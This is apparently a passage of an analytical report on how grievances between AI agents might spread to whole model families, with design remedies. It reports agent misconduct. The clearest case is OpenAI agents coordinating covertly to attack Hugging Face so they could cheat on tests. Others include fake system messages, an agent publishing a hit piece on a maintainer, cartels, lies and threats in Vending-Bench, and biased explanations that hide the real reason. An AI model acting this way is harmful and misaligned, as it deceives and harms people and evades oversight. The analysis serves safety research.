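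This is weaker evidence against group-level attribution than it sounds. Without the names, agents in the same mixed groups contributed something in at least 99 per cent of their decisions, so there was hardly any offence to hold against a family. Ordinary players also saw only the total in the pool, not what each agent had contributed. Each version ran only a few times, with no estimate of how much the results vary by chance.

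It would have been better to reveal the names in the mixed groups without a manager. Whenever Qwen and Grok played together in those groups, both drifted towards paying nothing by round 20. With the names visible, the other agents would have had both an offence and a model family to blame for it. In another setting, Del Giudice and colleagues found that names split groups into factions, although their agents had no individual payoffs.

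*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), the newest test with real names, placed five models in seven realistic work settings and measured how often each one helped, comforted or protected another agent. It found large differences in how agents treat one another. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for agents of their own family, but Grok 4.3 did less for other Grok agents than for any other agents.

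In a procurement task, Cassel and colleagues varied the other agent's model and its displayed name separately. Claude gave resources 51 per cent of the time to a GPT agent labelled as Claude, but only 15 per cent of the time to a Claude agent labelled as GPT, so its giving depended on the label rather than the model. This gap is much larger than the effect of an arbitrary group name in the experiment where giving used up the giver's own resources, although the two experiments used different versions of Claude and different measures.

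Claude did not usually mention the name when explaining its choices. It mostly said that helping a supposed Claude agent was efficient and that it refused the others to stay focused on its own task. It rated Claude and GPT as about equally capable, so low expectations of GPT's skill do not explain the difference. If the shop's agent behaved like this, a rejected GPT seller would not learn the real cause from the reason it was given, and might blame an old fraud for a rejection that came from a preference.

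These are effects of the label, because no agent had a history with the other's family. Agents did occasionally commit real offences. In a task where two agents shared a computing queue, a Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake system message telling it to cancel a job. Agents usually recognised such tricks, and one replied, "Nice try, but I know that's just a DM from you". Each session involved only one other agent, so the Kimi agent had no second Gemini agent to retaliate against.

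### Conditions that remain untested

One missing test is whether agents would give up something of their own to hurt a group. Chen's agents could spend points to leave, to display their group's badge or to disown a member, but not to destroy another agent's points. An agent benefits from withholding points, so withholding shows hostility less clearly than giving up points to hurt others would. In the human experiments by Hugh-Jones and Leroch, a few people did pay to hurt members of a defector's group.

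Agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) could pay to take points from one another, but they were not divided into groups. Their punishment often fell on those who had contributed most, but it was not revenge. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size.

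Other agents retaliate much more readily. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a simulated town of Grok agents in which one agent punched another, named Anchor, within hours of the start. Anchor punched back at once, and chains of punches, threats and thefts continued for the whole run. Anchor answered each attacker individually, and since all the agents ran on Grok, there was no rival model family to blame. A Claude Sonnet agent that had broken no rules in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents retaliated in a town of mixed models. That mixed town would be a natural place to look for revenge on bystanders.

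Agents can also turn on a whole group without any individual offence. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two arbitrary groups and repeatedly inserted statements into their memories. Agents told that the other group threatened their safety and resources committed more hostile acts against it. Because the researchers supplied this belief, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would form it after one fraud.

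It does offer some evidence on whether hostility in such a conflict leads to more hostility, because both groups could act for three simulated days. Hostile acts peaked early and then became less frequent, even though the threatening statements continued. More hostility in one hour led to only slightly more in the next. Chen's experiments cannot address this question because each test decision stands alone and the other group cannot respond. The third link of a spiral, a reply from the accused group, remains untested for grievances that start with a single offence.

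Long-lived memory is also untested. Chen's agents saw a full record of at most 30 rounds. An agent that trades for months may have to summarize its records, and it could keep a note that GPT sellers are unreliable after losing the entries that would show the note was based on one sale.

A direct test would not be difficult to build. The buyer's agent would see the sellers' real model names, lose money to a fraudulent GPT seller, and then choose between a second GPT seller and a Gemini seller, with identical offers and no records. Control runs without the fraud would show how much of any difference comes from the names alone. Varying the number of earlier honest deals from none to thirty would show whether a long record is what protects innocent sellers. Another version would let the rejected seller's colleagues learn of the refusal and respond, and let either side pay to harm the other.

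## Where could such conflicts arise in real use, and how serious would they be?

A quarrel between two AI agents can become a feud between groups only if the system they work in lets it spread. The repair shop's marketplace would need five features:

- lasting memory, so that a cheated agent still knows about the fraud in its next session
- visible provider or model names, so that it can tell which sellers belong to the cheat's group
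- a shared record of offences, so that agents that lost nothing can also react
- the power to harm or exclude others
- few human checks, so that nobody steps in while the quarrel is small

The shared record probably matters most. In the earlier example of ten buyers, it turned a quarrel that would have died out into one that grew.

Agents with several of these features already exist. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents lasting memory, email accounts, a shared chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents passed libellous claims and unsafe practices on to one another. One overreacted wildly by disabling its own email program to protect a secret, but it was not taking revenge, and a researcher had approved the step. The agents rarely started anything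 without human direction, even when their owners told them to act on their own, so a feud would need agents with more initiative.

The table compares four places where agents meet.

| Setting | Memory and shared records | Visible model names | What one side can do to the other | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared codebase | Yes, in notes and the history of changes | Sometimes | Undo, block or sabotage work | Strong where people review changes |
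| Agent marketplace | Only if the platform or the agents keep records | Depends on the platform | Refuse to trade, or cheat | Weak for small sales |
| Automated blocking of web traffic | Yes, in block lists | Often, but easy to fake | Exclude | Weak once the rule is in place |
| Cyber defence | Yes, in logs and shared warnings | Rarely reliable | Exclude, or attack if its owner allows it | Weak for blocking, stronger for anything more |

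Agents have the most opportunity for sabotage in shared codebases. Anthropic gives no details of the real behaviour that inspired its experiment with a three-way fight over a program, but the agents in that experiment controlled the shared machine and nobody was watching them. In an ordinary software project, by contrast, a person can usually see who changed what and reverse it.

Anthropic points out that agents in marketplaces currently have no reputation at stake, nowhere to appeal, and no other agents that remember them. This makes fraud easier but also hinders feuds. If a platform introduced ratings to deter fraud, it would also give agents the record of past behavior they need to carry on a feud, especially if it rated whole model families.

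Automated blocking already works on groups, because one rule can shut out every agent that gives a certain name. The excluded agents can usually do little except go elsewhere. *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing* (Taylor, 2026) describes a block in the other direction, an automated check that can stop ChatGPT's agents from opening a website. The check is a safety measure and site owners can ask for a review, but if two automated systems each treated a block as a sign of danger, they could end up cutting each other off.

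A mistake about who is responsible could do the most damage in cyber defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they worked partly from a hacked system belonging to an uninvolved customer of another company. Defensive software that automatically struck back would have hit that customer. Hugging Face instead cut off the agents' access and asked the other company to do the same.

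### How fast could a grievance spread?

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence on how large numbers of agents share information. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A complaint about GPT sellers could presumably spread just as quickly.

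The agents also acted alike. Of the 533 already on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but expected it to help them cheat on their tests and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They often understood messages that looked too short to make sense, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models. Anderson (2026) concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a Cooperative AI Foundation analysis, that when one copy starts to misbehave in a certain situation, others are likely to follow. An agent that saw its peers refusing GPT sellers might do the same only because they did.

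Agents also quarrelled on the board. One found that somebody had overwritten its work after it had asked the others to hold off. It suspected someone "reckless or malign" and planned to restore its own version and post a veto, but it blamed an unknown individual rather than a group. After another agent accidentally posted under somebody else's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to make individual senders easier to identify. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages.

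The agents' response to being shut out is also mildly reassuring, since METR does not describe any of them retaliating. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the agents that were still running waited, considered other ways in, or told their peers that the route no longer worked. One thought the server was just overloaded.

All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so none of this shows how two rival groups would behave. The tests were also unusual because, as Anderson notes, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

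### Do people judge all AIs by one?

People may spread blame more widely than agents do, and a person who runs a website can act on that blame by excluding millions of agents at once. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 720 people to read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant disrupted its colleagues' work by deliberately installing malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally in various ways.

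| Who was rated | After the ordinary act | After the harmful act | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |

One bad chatbot damaged the reputation of chatbots in general more than half as much as it damaged its own. For human assistants, the proportion was about a third, but the difference in damage to the two groups' reputations was not statistically significant.

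In a second experiment with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still counted against all AIs when people thought Ezal was an AI, but it did not count against all humans when they thought Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike because AIs are an out-group. People also have a lifetime's experience of other humans, so one more bad example should hardly change their opinion of humans in general.

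Practical failures have a similar effect. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, in which an AI made mistakes running a government welfare programme. People generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one human's failure to other humans, an effect Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found the same pattern in four further experiments and attributes it to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

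These are opinions about imaginary cases, and nobody had to give up a useful service to act on them. They are also about AI as a whole. If the repair shop's owner reasons this way after the fraud, the owner will probably ban all AI sellers, including Claude agents. That would be unfair to honest sellers, but it would not set Claude agents against GPT agents.

### From blame to bans

Open-source software projects, which let outsiders propose changes to their code, have gone furthest in excluding AI. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some now receive hundreds at once, and each can take hours to check. Some projects ban only the people who send bad reports, while others have closed their reward schemes to everyone.

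One of these is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes how curl's author stopped paying for reports of security flaws, though people can still submit them. More than 15 per cent of the reports were once valid, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent were, and curl's author blames AI-generated reports for much of the decline. Chiang explains that proposed code changes have caused no such trouble, because each has to pass 200 automated checks before anyone spends time on it.

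By 20 November 2026, 24 of the 221 major projects in Chiang's count banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted AI-assisted work on conditions such as disclosure or human review. The bans generally apply to AI as a whole. For example, one policy quoted by Open Source Says No, the website that tracks these rules, names tools from several companies and excludes them all. Members of the code-hosting service Codeberg voted 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects (those written largely by AI), as Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) report in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*. Such rules can also exclude people. According to Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, a Reddit forum that barred AI projects also adopted rules that shut out programmers who work alone and people who do not speak English.

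Commercial websites more often single out particular providers. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge, reports that Amazon objected to continued access by Meta's shopping agent, Muse. Users have also reported blocks on agents from xAI and OpenAI. But these are weak examples of group punishment, because a business may exclude a provider's agents without retaliating for anything. It may want money, fear fraud or prefer to sell to customers directly. Yelp allows agents whose providers pay for its data, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab cite security.

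False names can turn a dispute with one provider into a barrier for everyone. In early 2025, Amazon's crawlers, programs that copy web pages, overloaded a server run by the developer Xe Iaso. cusy's *How LLM agents endanger open-source projects* reports that when Iaso tried to filter them out, they gave false names and changed their network addresses. Iaso then built a tool called Anubis, which makes every visitor's computer solve a puzzle before opening the site. Publishers have made a similar change by admitting only approved bots. When People Inc. did so, the number of bot names it blocked rose from about 2,100 to over 30,000, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. The larger block almost certainly included some bots that had given People Inc. no cause for complaint.

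The clearest case of an agent retaliating after exclusion came in February 2026. A volunteer for matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had applied the project's general policy on generative AI, adopted amid a surge of poor AI-assisted contributions. *automated public shaming of open source* adds that the project had reserved the task as practice for newcomers. Willison (2026) thought the agent could have published the attack on its own, but noted that its operator could just as easily have told it to.

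### Likelihood and harm

None of these incidents shows all four links of a spiral. Anthropic's three-way fight had no bystanders. The bans affect agents that did nothing wrong, but the excluded agents have not retaliated as a group. The matplotlib case comes closest, because a rule against AI contributions led to a rejection and then an attack. Even in that case, a single agent attacked the person who had rejected its own work.

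The possible outcomes differ greatly in likelihood and severity. The ratings below are judgments based on this evidence, not measured risks.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of AI agents in general | Already happening | Usually small for each block, larger for honest agents that meet many blocks |
| Lost trade between model families | Plausible, but hard to detect | Mostly financial |
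| Sabotage between agents that share a system | Occasional, mainly when their orders conflict | Serious if they control important systems |
| Escalation between organisations | Unlikely | Potentially very large |

Organisations have alternatives to retaliation that agents lack. Meta responded to Amazon's block by making agreements with other retailers, including Walmart and Best Buy. Amazon went to court to keep out Perplexity's shopping agents and won an order in March 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation complained publicly after finding that OpenAI agents had edited its private wikis and overloaded its servers, according to TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*.

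The offender's side can also calm a dispute. Hays and Jamali (2026), in *OpenAI bots meddled with multiple US government agency sites*, report that OpenAI warned dozens of institutions that its agents might have interfered with their websites. According to Ginzburg (2026), in *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, OpenAI then moved the training of its advanced models into a closed environment with stored copies of web pages. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet disconnect its systems from the internet completely. A provider restraining its own agents is roughly the policing from within that Fearon and Laitin described. But it works at human speed, so it would come too late to stop two automated systems already attacking each other.

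### When agents are too loyal

Agents that cooperate too readily can also do harm. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Anderson found no evidence that any agent had tried to report the group or stop it, although the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

Sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. This counts as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma between the sellers, but a repair shop buying phones from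 them would pay more.

Hostility and collusion can appear together. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude agents formed illegal cartels and also lied, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and that it disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Training against either hostility or collusion may therefore worsen the other.

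Some distrust between model families may be useful, because a GPT agent might be more willing than another Claude agent to report a cartel of Claude agents. Anderson recommends that companies use a different model, ideally from another family, to monitor their agents. The monitor would have to judge the agents by what they did, since a grudge against their family could lead it to raise false alarms.

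## Does contact between groups reduce hostility, and could it work for AI agents?

Bringing members of hostile groups together can make them friendlier, but the most careful experiments find only a small improvement on average. People's attitudes also improve less towards the rest of the other group than towards the members they met. For the repair shop's agent, contact would mean buying more phones from GPT sellers after the fraud instead of avoiding them.

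American social scientists began to study whether contact between groups reduces hostility in the early 20th century, and the desegregation of workplaces and housing later gave them stronger evidence. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes a study of the US Merchant Marine in which white sailors who had made more voyages with Black sailors had more positive racial attitudes. Another study compared two housing projects in New York, which assigned flats regardless of race, with two in Newark, which put Black and white residents in separate buildings. White women in the New York projects thought more highly of their Black neighbours than white women in the Newark projects did.

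The psychologist Gordon Allport developed such findings into the contact hypothesis in his 1954 book *The Nature of Prejudice*. He did not think that all contact would help, and warned that with casual contact, "the more contact the more trouble". He expected prejudice to fall under four conditions:

- equal status, so that neither group ranks above the other in the situation
- common goals
- cooperation to reach those goals
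- support from authorities, law or custom

Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, tested three explanations for why contact might work: people may learn more about the other group, feel less anxious about meeting its members, or become better at seeing things from their side. The evidence supported all three, but knowledge seemed to matter less than anxiety and empathy. This is discouraging for AI agents, because knowledge is what they could most easily gain.

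### How large is the effect in people?

In their 2006 review, Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies covering 250,089 participants from 38 countries. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21, so contact accounts for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Contact was associated with less prejudice even where nobody had arranged Allport's conditions, but the correlation was stronger in programmes designed to meet them (−0.29 compared with −0.20). Attitudes towards the whole group improved almost as much as attitudes towards the individuals people had met.

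Most of these studies were surveys, and people who are already less prejudiced may seek out more contact. The review's experiments, which avoid this problem, found a stronger correlation of −0.34. But they were few, and many measured attitudes immediately after the contact.

In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) counted only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after the contact began. They found 27, of which 24 reported less prejudice. The average reduction was 0.39 standard deviations, but only 0.25 for prejudice against ethnic, racial and religious groups and immigrants. None of the experiments on racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25.

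Larger experiments also tended to find weaker effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The average effect was 0.016 standard deviations in the three experiments whose researchers had published an analysis plan in advance, and 0.451 in the others.

Newer reviews cover many more experiments. Clochard, in *Reducing Prejudice*, combined 61 papers with more than 30,000 participants and found an average effect of about 0.3, again with signs of publication bias. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, tried to remove this bias by searching public registries for experiments that researchers had announced before analysing the results, and using only the outcomes they had named in advance as the most important. Across 41 experiments with 39,623 participants, contact alone had an average effect of 0.08.

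The last column of the table shows what each average would mean for a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone would accept a neighbour from the other group. The figures are for a case where half of people would say yes without contact.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect (standard deviations) | Share saying yes after contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | 71–72% |
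| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomised experiments | 0.39 | 69–70% |
| Clochard | 61 papers | about 0.3 | 65% |
| Lowe | 41 pre-registered experiments | 0.08 | 54% |

Lowe's figure is the best guide to what a new programme would achieve, but many of the programmes it is based on involved little contact. The median was one hour, and in half of the programmes each participant met only one member of the other group.

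Allport's conditions did not explain why some results were stronger than others. In-person programmes that met all four conditions were no more effective than the rest. But when researchers randomly varied a single condition within an experiment, contact usually worked better with the condition than without it. The conditions therefore seem to help but are not enough to produce a large effect.

### Teammates, opponents and strangers

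One of the most demanding tests of whether contact reduces hostility took place in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes in 2014. Many of them believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) organised two-month football leagues for Christian amateur teams and randomly added three Muslim players to some teams and three Christian players to others. The Muslim players had also fled the Islamic State.

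Christians with Muslim teammates became much friendlier towards Muslim players. They were 13 percentage points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team the next season and 26 points more likely to vote to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim on another team. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims.

Mousa also measured how the Christian players behaved away from football. She invited every player to a mixed social evening and gave each one an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul. Those who had played with Muslims were not detectably more likely to attend the evening or use the voucher. Contact had changed how they treated Muslims in the league, but they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering just as much as the other Christians did.

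Contact can worsen relations between groups when their members compete. VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* describes an earlier experiment in which Lowe randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket teams. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and traded more efficiently with other castes. Playing against men from other castes reduced both cross-caste friendships and trading efficiency. A purchasing agent and a seller's agent are partly teammates and partly opponents, because both gain from a sale but each wants a better price. An honest sale after hard bargaining might therefore improve relations between their groups less than successful work on a shared project.

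Spending time only with one's own group may also increase discrimination. Paluck and colleagues describe an experiment in which Scacco and Warren gave young Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria 16 weeks of computer lessons in either mixed or single-religion classes. Mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes increased discrimination compared with taking no class. If agents respond similarly, contact might do more to prevent favouritism among agents that would otherwise deal only with their own model family than to reduce existing hostility.

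### Bad contact may count for more

More contact also means more chances for bad encounters. Barlow, Paolini and colleagues (2012), in *The Contact Caveat*, asked Australians about their contact with Black Australians, Muslim Australians or asylum seekers. For all three groups, bad contact predicted more prejudice more strongly and consistently than good contact predicted less prejudice. These were surveys, so the link may exist because prejudiced people had more unpleasant encounters or remembered more of them.

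Paolini and Harwood (2014) suggest that this imbalance arises because bad contact makes people more aware of the other person's group, so they are more likely to connect the experience with everyone in it. Good contact draws less attention to the group, so its benefit may not extend beyond that person.

An agent's notes could create the same imbalance without any emotion. The shop's agent has a reason to record that the fraudulent seller ran on GPT, but after an ordinary sale it may record only that the phone arrived. Months later, every note that mentions GPT would be about a problem, even if most GPT sellers had been honest.

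### A simulated town under threat

Abdurahman and colleagues built a virtual town that offers some evidence on contact between language-model agents. Each agent stood in for a person, with a human age, occupation and personality, and the aim was to learn about human conflict, not about how agents behave in markets.

The researchers tested two kinds of threat. Under material threat, statements in an agent's memory said that the agent strongly felt the other group was threatening it physically and economically. Under symbolic threat, the statements were about threats to its values and traditions. When a threat was absent, the statements denied it. The researchers ran each of the four combinations ten times, and another language model judged which of the agents' actions were hostile.

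Material threat caused more hostility than symbolic threat, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 in the statistical model. Symbolic threat added almost nothing when material threat was also present. It worked mainly by making agents think more highly of their own group than of the other. Hateful language did not lead to more hostile acts later.

Abdurahman and colleagues also examined the activations of Mistral Small, the model that all the agents ran on. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model produces as it reads. The researchers averaged them over 120 short stories about a threat and subtracted the average for similar stories without one, which gave them a pattern associated with threat. They found a pattern for hostility similarly, by comparing the model's activations when it gave hostile and peaceful responses to the same encounters.

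They then steered the model by adding the hostility pattern to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model responded to 20 new encounters. GPT-4o rated the responses' hostility on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.63 without steering, 4.44 with the pattern added and 1.40 with it subtracted. Adding the threat patterns also increased hostility, but much less. The model therefore has internal states that affect its behaviour somewhat as a feeling of threat would, whether or not it feels anything.

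Agents that had more non-hostile contact with the other group in one hour committed fewer hostile acts in the next. Each one-unit increase in the contact measure went with about 37 per cent fewer hostile acts (coefficient −0.46). For the town as a whole, the reduction was about 26 per cent (coefficient −0.30).

This does not prove that contact reduced hostility, because the agents chose whom to talk to instead of being assigned contact at random. An agent with peaceful plans for the day might both chat with outsiders and avoid fights. The kind of threat an agent faced did not predict how much contact it had, which rules out threat type as an alternative explanation but does not rule out the agent's plans.

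Keeping the groups apart also seemed to reduce hostility. In a second set of 160 simulations, hostile acts were less frequent overall when the two groups lived in separate parts of the town, although majority groups did not become more peaceful. Less contact can reduce opportunities for conflict as well as for friendship.

The result may also depend on the model. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral because, in early tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility completely or refused to produce it. Agents built on such models might have much less hostility for contact to reduce.

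### What contact could teach an agent

An agent can learn from contact only if it remembers the contact. An instance that forgets everything after each session loses its good experiences along with its bad ones. If it records a fraud but not the honest sales that follow, more contact will not improve its opinion of the other group.

Suppose the shop's agent does keep complete records. It starts with no idea how common fraud is among GPT sellers and treats every possible rate as equally likely. It then buys one phone from each of several sellers and is cheated on the first purchase. After n honest sales, the standard estimate of the risk from the next seller is

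2/(n + 3).

The risk is two thirds immediately after the fraud. In the earlier example of a $200 phone worth $260 to the shop, buying is worthwhile only once the risk falls below about 23 per cent, which takes six honest sales. If the agent gives the fraud twice the weight of an honest sale, it takes ten honest sales.

| Honest sales after the fraud | Estimated risk if all sales count equally | Estimated risk if the fraud counts double |
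|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% |
| 6 | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 15% | 21% |

The agent would have to make the first of these purchases while it still expected to lose money, so it tends to avoid them and doesn't find out whether it was wrong. Agents have an advantage over people here because they can share complete records. Six shops could each buy one phone and share what happened, so no single shop would have to take all the risk.

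### Do anxiety and empathy have counterparts?

AI agents may not have anxiety in the sense of an unpleasant feeling that fades with familiarity. The threat patterns in Mistral suggest that something could play a similar role, but they came from statements that the researchers kept putting into the agents' memories. A shop owner who writes "beware of GPT sellers" into an agent's instructions would have the same effect, because the agent would read the warning at the start of every session, however well the last sale had gone.

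Contact was associated with less hostility in the virtual town, even though the threatening statements never stopped. If contact reduced the hostility, it can't have done so simply by removing the belief that the other group was dangerous. Memories of friendly encounters may have counteracted the statements. An agent with a standing warning might likewise make an exception for a seller it knew well.

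Empathy has a clearer counterpart in AI agents, since an agent can work out another's point of view without sharing its feelings. The agents that made peace in Anthropic's three-way fight typically did so after realising that the others had conflicting orders. They had already been in contact, by interfering with one another's work, but they also needed some explanation of why the others were acting that way.

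Encouraging people to empathise during contact can backfire. *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a trial with Lebanese participants and refugees in which empathy lessons were promising on their own but had the most negative results when combined with contact. The researchers suggest that being asked to empathise during the meetings made Lebanese participants feel threatened.

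### Would Allport's conditions help agents?

The games that Del Giudice and colleagues used to study model names nearly met three of Allport's conditions. Every agent had one vote, all won or lost together, and they had to cooperate to win. Visible family names still split them into factions and made them less successful. The groups had no earlier conflict, so the games did not test whether contact can reduce existing hostility, but they show that equal status and a common goal do not prevent agents from taking sides.

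Support from authority might matter more for agents than for people, because agents usually try to follow their operator's instructions. An operator could tell the shop's agent to judge every seller on its own record. But if the agent complied, the instruction would have reduced the hostility, and contact might add nothing.

### One generous agent does not redeem its group

Chen tested whether one agent's good deed improves how others treat its group. After ten rounds of sharing points, agents read that a member of their own group had won a tournament and shared the prize with the whole group. Chen expected this to make them more generous to the other members too.

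Sharing the prize changed agents' treatment of uninvolved members by no more than 0.15 points out of 10 on every model tested except the two smallest. The sharer did benefit. On GPT-5.6 Terra, a winner who had cheated received 5.6 points after sharing the prize and none otherwise.

The result may not apply to a GPT seller that tries to restore its family's reputation, for two reasons. The sharer belonged to the agents' own group, so the experiment did not test generosity from an outsider. Also, many of the stronger models were already giving points only to their own group, which left little room for improvement.

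Another of Chen's experiments is closer to the result from Iraq. After agents moved to a new group, five of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, kept giving points to members of their old group who had treated them well. But this goodwill did not extend to strangers with the old group's label, and among strangers they favoured the new group.

Repeated contact could have a larger effect, because agents that have watched a group over many rounds readily expect the same behaviour from members they have never met. They may generalise more in this way than the Iraqi footballers did. A long run of honest sales by other GPT sellers could therefore help an honest GPT seller, just as a long run of frauds can damage one.

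It is unknown how many good rounds it takes to outweigh a bad start. Chen's invented histories do not test this, because they were consistent from beginning to end. Merely avoiding further trouble may not be enough, since fifteen quiet rounds did little to restore victims' attachment to a group that had betrayed them.

The variety of sellers probably matters as well as the number of sales. VoxDev describes a field experiment in India by Chakraborty, Ghosh, Lowe and Nellis that compared meeting many members of another group with spending more time with one. Meeting many people corrected false beliefs about the group, while spending longer with one person built social and economic ties. Neither fully changed how people treated the wider group.

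If an agent mainly gains knowledge from contact, meeting many members of a group should help it more than dealing repeatedly with one. Twenty honest sales by one GPT seller would give the shop's agent good reason to trust that seller, but they could all reflect one careful owner's instructions. One honest sale from each of twenty sellers with different owners would be much better evidence about GPT sellers in general.

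## Which designs could stop retaliation from spreading?

Contact with a group changes an agent's view of it only after many purchases, while rules about what agents see, count and punish could work immediately. The easiest rule to implement is probably to count each offence only once, however many agents report it. That would keep a quarrel from growing, but it would not protect honest sellers from unfair suspicion, so a marketplace would need other designs too.

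The table shows which of a spiral's four links each design could break.

| Design | Link it could break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding model names | Extension to the offender's group | Agents lose true information about a model family |
| Individual records | Extension to the offender's group | Less privacy, and fake or discarded identities |
| Limits on retaliation | Growth from round to round | Cheats may take advantage |
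| Repair after an offence | Retaliation in return | The other side may not believe it |
| Provider policing and arbitration | The first retaliation, and retaliation in return | Slow, and providers have a stake in the outcome |

### Hiding model names

If the repair shop's agent cannot see which model a seller runs on, it cannot hold one GPT seller's fraud against another. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only facts that matter for the task, while an orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) keeps the model names for routing, debugging and accountability. A marketplace could likewise show buyers a phone's condition, price and delivery date, and keep the seller's model on file for fraud investigations.

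Writing style could reveal which model wrote a message even when names are hidden, so Del Giudice and colleagues measured how well each model could predict other agents' messages. Messages from its own family were slightly easier to predict, by at most about 7 per cent per character, whether or not the agents saw labels. But agents sided with those who shared their label rather than those who wrote like them. Style alone therefore seems too weak to create factions, at least among the open models tested.

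Replacing the names with other shared labels would not help, since colours divided the agents too. Hiding names works better when done from the start, because agents in Chen's experiments still recognised familiar individuals after the labels were removed.

Showing agents more information about individuals may also help. In a version of Chen's experiment with rich and poor groups, GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group by 4.0 points when it could see how much each agent owned, compared with 6.7 points when it could not.

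The drawback is that a buyer cannot act on a family's real faults. Suppose half the sellers run on GPT and half on Gemini, and the shop thinks it 80 per cent likely that all the agents in a family share one disposition. Under that assumption, one fraud by a GPT seller in the earlier example raised the risk from the next GPT seller to 81 per cent and left the risk from a Gemini seller at 5 per cent. If the shop cannot tell the families apart, the risk from any new seller is 43 per cent. That is well above the 23 per cent at which the phone stops being worth buying, so the shop would stop buying from everybody.

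The marketplace still has the names, so it could compare fraud rates between families and suspend one that cheats. Buyers would have to trust it to do this. On the open web, where agents often deal with each other directly, there may be no orchestrator to keep the names.

### Individual records

Others can limit blame to the offending agent only if they can tell it apart from the rest of its group. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an identifier with two parts, one shared by all instances of the system and one unique to that instance. They treat an instance as roughly one chat session, which keeps its identifier if the user reloads it. The identifier would link to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created the instance or were created by it.

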